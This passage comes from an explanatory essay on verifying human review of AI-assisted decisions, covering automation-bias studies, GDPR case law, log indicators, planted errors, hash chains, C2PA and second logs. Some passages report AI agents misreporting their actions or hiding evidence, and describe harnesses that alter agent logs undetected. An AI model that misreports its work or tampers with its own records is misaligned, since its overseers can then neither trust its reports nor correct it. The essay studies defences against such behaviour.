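| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | 44 doctors in Pakistan, after 20 hours of training in AI | With sound advice in all six cases: 85% | With errors in three of the six: 73% |

In the first experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues told the radiologists that an AI system had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those 12 images wrong.

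Sarah Jabbour and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the AI. The highlighting did not reliably keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model, even when it marked areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

In the Pakistani trial, doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's answers, and their training had covered how to assess such answers critically. The 12-point fall in accuracy is an average over six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where ChatGPT's answers were sound, accuracy on the other three fell by about 23 points.

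Errors were much more common in these experiments than in many working systems, and reviewers who rarely see an error might be worse at catching one. On the other hand, doctors at work can order another test or ask a colleague, which might help them do better. A log of the experiments would have looked reassuring because it would have shown that the doctors saw the evidence and gave an answer, even though they often agreed with a mistake.

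### What European law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes it legally important whether human review is real or nominal. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, each with safeguards, cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that can show human involvement avoids the restriction altogether, so it has a reason to add a person's signature.

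The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, human involvement has to be meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Cigna's directors, who did not work under these guidelines, presumably had the authority and competence. But according to ProPublica they never opened the files, so they could not have considered all the relevant data.

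The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber in April 2023. Uber had cut off drivers for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found the human involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge, so a list of their names would not have been enough.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, since the bank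 could not explain the score and the agency could deny having made a decision.

The court relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. This makes the legal test harder to satisfy with paperwork, because extra signatures at the bank do not change how often refusals follow the score. But the same pattern could arise if bank staff studied every application and found that the score was nearly always right. The judgment gives no threshold for "strongly" and does not make clear how much independent work by the bank would be enough.

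In February 2025 the same court held, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach an automated result. That year the Dutch data protection authority consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention, covering reviewers, software design and the work process. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the result. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns in guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. None of these rules sets a minimum reading time or rate of disagreement.

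### What a process log can indicate

An institution that wants to detect nominal review has four obvious things to measure:

| Indicator | Warning sign | How staff can meet a target without judging |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Approvals faster than anyone could read | Leave the file open and do something else |
| Material opened | Nobody opened the evidence | Click through every document |
| Rate of disagreement | A reviewer never departs from the tool | Reject a few cases at random |
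| Written reasons | The same sentence appears in every case | Have a model write reasons that fit each file |

A bad value on one of these measures is much stronger evidence about whether a person judged than a good value is. An approval after 1.2 seconds shows that nobody read a ten-page file, but a person could also take five minutes to approve the file without reading it. The EU AI Act's logging duties mostly don't cover any of the four measures.

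Each indicator also becomes less informative once staff know that managers will judge them by it. A target for the rate of disagreement can even increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose software scores 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, and the office expects each reviewer to reverse 25 results. A careful reviewer could meet the target by reversing 25 of the errors, which would leave 25 wrong decisions. Another reviewer could meet it by reversing 25 results at random, which would correct about one error but spoil about 24 correct decisions. The office would then have about 73 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed anything.

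Even without a target, a disagreement rate is hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that the tool is good, that it gets only easy cases, or that nobody is checking. Reversals on appeal might help distinguish these explanations, but Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal PxDx refusals. The institution could instead have a second person decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first decision.

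Written reasons used to be the most demanding of the four because the writer had to know the case. A language model can now produce specific, plausible reasons for either outcome in seconds, so the quality of the reasons is no longer good evidence that the reviewer thought about the case. They are still worth requiring because somebody can check them against the file and ask the reviewer about them.

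Logs can also omit whether the reviewer could still have changed anything. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on an EU discussion forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show, six months later, what a clinician saw when overriding an AI recommendation and whether intervention was possible. In a reply, Royce Priem points out that a system may record an override without recording whether the action was still reversible. For example, if a payment goes out at noon and a caseworker approves it at one, the review came too late to stop the payment, however long the caseworker spent reading.

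### Planting errors

A more direct test is to give reviewers some wrong answers and count how many they catch. Airport security teams already do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then notifies the screener that the image was a test. The ICO has suggested a similar test for AI-assisted decisions, called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading material that should lead them to disagree with the system.

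Suppose an office plants 20 wrongly scored claims in a caseworker's queue over several months. The caseworker catches 12 of them, or 60%, and also finds nine real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the queue contained about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real errors, and about six got through. But because the office planted only 20 claims, catching 12 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real errors between 11 and 25.

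Planted errors measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, which is the result an institution cares about, and it is hard to pass the test by just leaving a file open. A medical director who signed refusals 50 at a time would approve every planted error. Planting errors may also improve the review, because Wolfe's experiment suggests that people search better when they expect to find something.

The main difficulty is making the planted errors realistic. A caseworker who catches an obvious error, such as a wrong date of birth, may still miss a symptom left out of a summary. Staff may also learn what the planted errors look like or warn each other. The office must intercept any errors that staff miss, or a test could cost a real claimant money. It can also only plant errors where the right answer is known. A police force could add a nonexistent football match to a draft to see whether anyone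 looks it up, but it has no known right answer for whether a group of fans is too dangerous to admit.

A planted test can also measure the wrong thing. ICML, a machine-learning conference, banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models. According to Ye, it used hidden prompts to find possible violations, then rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break the ban. The prompts could catch reviewers who used a model, but Ye objects that they showed little about which parts of a review the reviewers had delegated or whether they could defend those parts.

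### Asking people to explain

Oral questioning tests whether somebody can defend a judgment. A senior officer could ask the police commander which earlier match most affected the risk rating, and what evidence would have changed that rating. A commander who had only signed the assessment would probably struggle by the second question. Follow-up questions are hard to prepare for, and people often discover how little they understand something only when they try to explain it.

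Universities have long questioned doctoral students about their work, and AI is making such exams cheaper. Panos Ipeirotis of New York University reported in late 2025 that a voice agent had examined 36 students for an average of 25 minutes each, at a total cost of about $15. He had begun questioning students after finding that some who handed in thoughtful work could not explain basic choices in it.

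Questioning favours confident speakers, and a person who is nervous or working in a second language may understand more than they can say on the spot. It also tests what somebody understands now, which they may have learned after signing, and the reasons they give may be the kind of later rationalisation that worries Brandes. Questioning is also a poor way to establish past facts, as the West Midlands chief constable's wrong answers to MPs showed. An institution should therefore ask soon after the decision and compare the answers with the log.

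STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a recorded version of this test for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The authors may be unable to answer basic questions when they present the work. A proof can be correct even if its author doesn't understand it, but researchers also use conferences to learn from each other.

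STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human and responsible for the submission, limits each to five papers, and makes submissions public under their names. Authors may use AI but must disclose substantive use. They must also submit a video explaining the work, its context and what is new in it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and at least one author must present it on camera. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

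The test takes little work for STOC to run. Watching one 25-minute video for each of the 1,665 submissions STOC lists would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. Preparing the video may also give authors some of the understanding the test is meant to check. They had two weeks between the deadlines for papers and videos, and somebody who spent that time learning to explain an AI-generated proof would give a better talk in June, which serves the conference's purpose even if the author contributed nothing to the proof.

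Reviewers can't ask follow-up questions during a recorded talk. An author can rehearse it or read out a script that a model wrote, and only one author has to appear, however many the paper lists. Letting reviewers reject a sound paper over its talk also disadvantages poor speakers, although STOC says that production quality won't count. The committee describes the new policies as experiments, and it could test this one by asking a random sample of authors a few live questions and checking whether those with good videos can answer them.

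## Can the records be falsified?

Cigna's scorecards were convincing evidence partly because the company had no reason to make its doctors' reviews look shorter than they were. People who know that a court or regulator will read a record have a reason to improve it. They can do so in five ways:

| Falsehood | Example | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Work left out | A company runs a safety test five times and records only the best result | Whoever would have to explain the other four |
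| AI text retyped as one's own | A student types out a chatbot's essay | People working under a ban on AI |
| Credit moved between people and AI | A consultant charges for analysis that a model did | Experts who sell their own judgment; in the other direction, companies that sell AI |
| Entries changed later | An auditor rewrites a note before an inspection | People whose original entry now looks bad |
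| Entries invented at the time | A reviewer logs a check that never took place | People short of time, or anyone who wants a decision to look careful |

People can also attribute their own work to an AI to avoid blame. In Birmingham, for example, the police could have blamed Copilot for the figure of 5,000 Dutch officers.

### Signatures, timestamps and hash chains

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a secret key. The signer's software computes a fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and combines it with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this secret key produced the signature and that the file still has the same hash. If the police commander signs the football assessment and somebody later changes "medium risk" to "high risk", the check fails. But the commander could sign a second version, put an earlier date on it and destroy the first.

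An outside timestamp prevents backdating. The force sends only the assessment's fingerprint, not the assessment itself, to an independent service, which adds the time and signs both with its own key. KPMG's staff could not have obtained an earlier timestamp for the minutes they wrote during an inspection. But a timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain time, so it would not have exposed minutes invented on the day of the supposed meeting.

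A hash chain protects a whole series of entries. Software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on all earlier entries. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of AI agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on timestamps.

This toy version uses three entries from the invented safety test. Each fingerprint is three times the previous one plus the number in the entry, with only the last two digits kept. The first entry has no earlier fingerprint to build on, so the chain starts from an agreed number, here 5. Suppose someone at the company later changes entry 2 to show that the analyst rejected 16 flags instead of 6, which would cut the confirmed deceptions from 31 to 21.

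| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The grader flags 37 transcripts | 3 × 5 + 37 = 52 | 52 |
| 2. The analyst rejects 6 flags (changed to 16) | 3 × 52 + 6 = 162, so 62 | 3 × 52 + 16 = 172, so 72 |
| 3. The analyst reads 40 unflagged transcripts | 3 × 62 + 40 = 226, so 26 | 3 × 72 + 40 = 256, so 56 |

If the forger changes only the entry, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 72 where the log has 62. If the forger also replaces the 62 with 72, entry 3 gives 56 where the log has 26. But if the forger then replaces the 26 with 56, the log is consistent again, and nobody can find the change by examining it. Only someone who wrote down the original 26 would notice. That person has to be outside the company, because a forger inside it could change their copy too.

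Real logs need much longer fingerprints than the toy version, where changing the 6 to 106 would still give the fingerprint 62. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible fingerprints, far too many for a forger to find a match by trial and error. The design also lets an organisation delete the contents of old entries for privacy while keeping their fingerprints, so the chain still works.

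Another variant requires a secret key to compute each fingerprint. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the check caught all 500 attempts to tamper with such a log by changing, deleting, reordering or forging entries. However, the simulated forgers did not have the key, and an institution falsifying its own log would have it.

Protection against tampering also depends on how often the outsider receives a new fingerprint. If the company sends one every evening, it can still rewrite that day's entries until then, or delete the newest ones without breaking the rest of the chain.

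In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare ways of storing these fingerprints. For internal audits, they consider it enough to keep a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite. Two organisations that trust the same timestamping service or public log can use that service or log. For parties that have not agreed on anyone to trust, they recommend a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since sending one fingerprint for every 100 events cost them $2.30 per 100,000 events.

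Bindschaedler and colleagues' design records what an AI agent proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what the approver saw and what happened next. It excludes the model's chain of thought. An auditor can check one event in a batch of 100 using about seven other fingerprints, without reading the other 99 events. But the blockchain holds only fingerprints, so if the operator loses or withholds the events themselves, the auditor can't read them. The researchers also state that completeness is not a goal. Their recorder protects the events that reach it but can't show whether any are missing.

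### Content credentials

The best-known use of signed provenance is C2PA, a standard from an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it attaches a manifest to a file, usually an image, video or recording. The manifest is a set of signed statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that adds a manifest.

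Using C2PA is voluntary, and taking a screenshot or uploading a file to most platforms removes the manifest, so a file without a manifest may have any origin. A watermark, a signal hidden in the content itself, carries less information but can survive some of these changes. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests using a watermark to lead readers back to the fuller record.

A valid manifest can still contain false statements. Its signature identifies the signing key and shows that the statements haven't changed since signing, but according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), it does not certify that they are true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) concludes that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. If a consultant signs a statement that no AI was used, a valid signature proves only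 that the consultant's key signed it.

C2PA also has flaws in the protections it does promise. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, report that outsiders can replace its timestamps without detection and that approved checking tools don't have to check for cancelled keys. After a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate. Months later, one checking tool still showed the signature as valid, while another showed it as invalid.

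Signed files can also become unverifiable when certificates expire. One image from an Arizona government trial passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. That is less than the 22 months for which American law requires officials to keep federal election records. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. Better engineering could fix these faults, but it would not ensure that the signer's statements are true.

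### Keeping a second log

Software can write a false log entry and still seal it correctly. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* using a harness, the software that passes messages between an AI agent's model and its tools and usually writes the agent's log. They made a harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain that sealed the entries passed the check in all 28 runs.

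Omissions also happen by accident. An unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model requested several actions at once, the harness rejected the request and recorded neither the request nor the rejection. The remaining entries looked complete and orderly.

Readers are not good at spotting altered records. Dai and colleagues made one careful change in each of 115 records. A panel of people flagged 37% of the changed records as altered, along with 10% of the genuine ones. One AI model caught 85% of the changed records but also flagged 42% of the genuine ones.

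The successful method compared the harness's log with a second log that the harness could not write to. The second log recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. If a message appears only in the second log, the harness left it out, and if it appears only in the harness's log, the harness invented or altered it. The researchers fixed their rules for this comparison before a new set of runs, in which it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records.

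They also tried a harder case in which the harness sent the model a false message that a failed software test had passed, and recorded the same message in its own log. The messages in both logs matched, but the second log also contained the test program's own result, which exposed the falsehood in all 11 cases.

These programming tasks all took seven minutes or less, so longer work may be harder to check. Whoever runs the second log could also rewrite it. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues compared their log with the copies kept by the company that supplied the model, and all 708 exchanges matched. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

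AI agents sometimes misreport their own actions or hide evidence of them, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) and METR both describe. An AI system should therefore not be able to write, change or delete the record that others use to check it.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through what a second log can establish, using an invented firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside. The firm's written policy covers emails with attachments, and requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. The agent keeps a log of what it sent, an authorisation server logs approvals, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. An auditor compares the three logs for March:

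| What the auditor finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| All three logs agree on an email and its approval | This email followed the policy |
| The agent's log says a user clicked "confirm", but the server's complete log has no approval | The firm's claim about March is false |
| The agent's log names no approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Nobody can tell whether this email followed the policy |
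| The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from its account | Somebody sent a fourth, but perhaps not the agent, because people share the account |

A single unapproved email would disprove the claim that the agent sent none in March, but to prove the claim, the auditor needs independent evidence that would have revealed any such email. If the agent sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log, the log would be the same as if it had never sent the email. No check of the log alone can tell these two cases apart, however well the log is sealed.

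The same argument applies to records that people keep. If the police analyst's own log is the only one, it can't prove that the analyst asked the model just once. The model supplier's log could, if the analyst used a work account, but it would not include a question the analyst asked another chatbot at home.

### Recording how people write

Some schools and publishers try to close that gap by recording the writing process. Grammarly Authorship tracks how long a document took, over how many sessions, and whether the writer typed or pasted each part (Tech & Learning, *Grammarly Authorship*). *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that logs typing, pasting, use of the built-in AI and each time the writer leaves the page, then issues a signed certificate with a replay of the session. *Humanly* states that this certificate "is not an authorship verdict", because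 writers can bring in text from another device.

Humanly also estimates whether a person or software did the typing. In a test, it identified 17 of 20 sessions in which an AI agent typed, and flagged none of the 17 in which people did. With so few human sessions, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 16%, by the same arithmetic as in the safety test. A person who copies an AI's essay from another screen would also count as a person typing. Condrey (2026) argues in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* that keystroke timing can confirm that a human used the keyboard, but not that the human thought of the text.

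Keystroke records may still reveal copying, because people who copy tend to pause and revise differently from people who write their own answers. Duolingo, which runs an online English exam, trained a model on 12,000 answers that supervisors had found to be copied and 126,000 that seemed honest. The model uses deletions and movements within the text as well as timing. Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, report that the model catches 41% of copied answers at a false alarm rate of 1%. The copied answers came from people whom the exam's other checks had caught, so the model may do worse with more skilful copiers.

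The model wrongly flagged honest test takers from some regions more often than others. Niu and colleagues call the differences between regions small, but out of 10,000 honest test takers from each region, the model would flag about 279 from Eastern Asia (2.8%) and 23 from Northern America (0.2%).

Human review removes only some of these mistakes. For *When Machines Mislead* (2025), Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee planted false copying alerts in real exam sessions without telling the supervisors. According to ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), the supervisors accepted half of them. After Duolingo redesigned the screen and told supervisors to look for independent evidence on video, they rejected 71% of the false alerts.

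Version histories are easier for a person to interpret. In *Reviewing students' version histories for AI*, a teacher reports that the students who excelled spent about four hours on an assignment over several days, starting with an outline and notes. Some students had a chatbot produce a detailed outline, which the teacher allowed, and then wrote the sentences themselves. Their histories might look much like those of students who planned the essay alone, and only one student provided a link to the chatbot session.

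Honest people bear much of the burden. The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025) describes a Houston student who got zero on an assignment worth 15% of her grade because her professor suspected AI use, and reports that students now record their screens for hours to protect themselves. Companies promote tools for tricking teachers and AI detectors, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026). In the Humanly study, some writers felt uneasy about being recorded in such detail.

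A school could reduce this burden by letting students choose between a version history and a short conversation about the essay. It should also tell them in advance what it records, who can see the records and when it will delete them. A missing history should not count as proof of cheating, since honest students also write on paper or lose files.

### Who should keep the record?

The technical defences work against different falsehoods:

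| Falsehood | Signature | Outside timestamp | Hash chain with an outside copy | Second log | Recording of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work left out | No | No | Only if somebody logged it first | Yes, if the work passed through it | Only work in the recorded editor |
| AI text retyped | No | No | No | Only if the person used a logged AI account | Sometimes |
| Credit moved | Identifies who made the claim | Can show that a person's draft came first | Can show the order of drafts | Shows what the model supplied | Shows typing and pasting, not ideas |
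| Entries changed later | Only if the forger lacks the key | Yes, for stamped versions | Yes | Yes, where both logs cover the event | Only if somebody outside holds a copy |
| Entries invented at the time | Identifies the signer | Only if backdated | No | Yes, for events it covers | Sometimes |

Only the fourth row is close to a solved problem. For the rest, institutions need people who can compare the record with something else.

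Separate custody makes that comparison possible. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust the operator if the log stays within the operator's own systems. A benefits office could log its caseworkers' decisions itself and have its software supplier log the scores. Every day, the office would send the latest fingerprint of each log to an outside auditor. Splitting the logs between departments is weaker, because one manager may control both. In Zhao's example, the firm runs all three systems, and no outsider holds a fingerprint of the agent's log.

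Someone then has to check the files against the supplier's log and the original evidence. Suppose an inspector checks 60 of an office's 1,000 files, chosen at random. If staff have falsified 5% of the files, the chance of picking at least one of these is about 1 − 0.95^60, or 95%. If they have falsified only one file, the chance of picking it is 6%. Spot checks are therefore much more likely to detect widespread falsification than a single falsified file. Auditors at KPMG used stolen inspection lists to decide which files to improve, so the inspector should choose the files after the office has closed them and give no warning.

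Colleagues can expose what was left out of a log. If a company runs a safety test five times and records only one run, the engineer who ran the test knows about the other four. Engineers are more likely to speak up if they can report to someone outside their management and the law protects them from dismissal. The EU AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act, but leaving a test run out of an internal report may not be an infringement. An institution could close that gap by protecting people who report falsified records under its own policy.

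Penalties have to make up for the low chance of being caught. If that chance is 6%, a penalty of about 17 times the gain would deter someone who weighs only the money. American federal law allows up to 20 years in prison for knowingly falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation. Missing records need a penalty too, or losing a log will be safer than keeping a bad one. Zhao recommends that auditors report a lost log as a failure in its own right, even when they can't tell what it contained. Staff who make honest mistakes should be able to add a dated correction without being punished for the original error, so that they have less reason to hide it.
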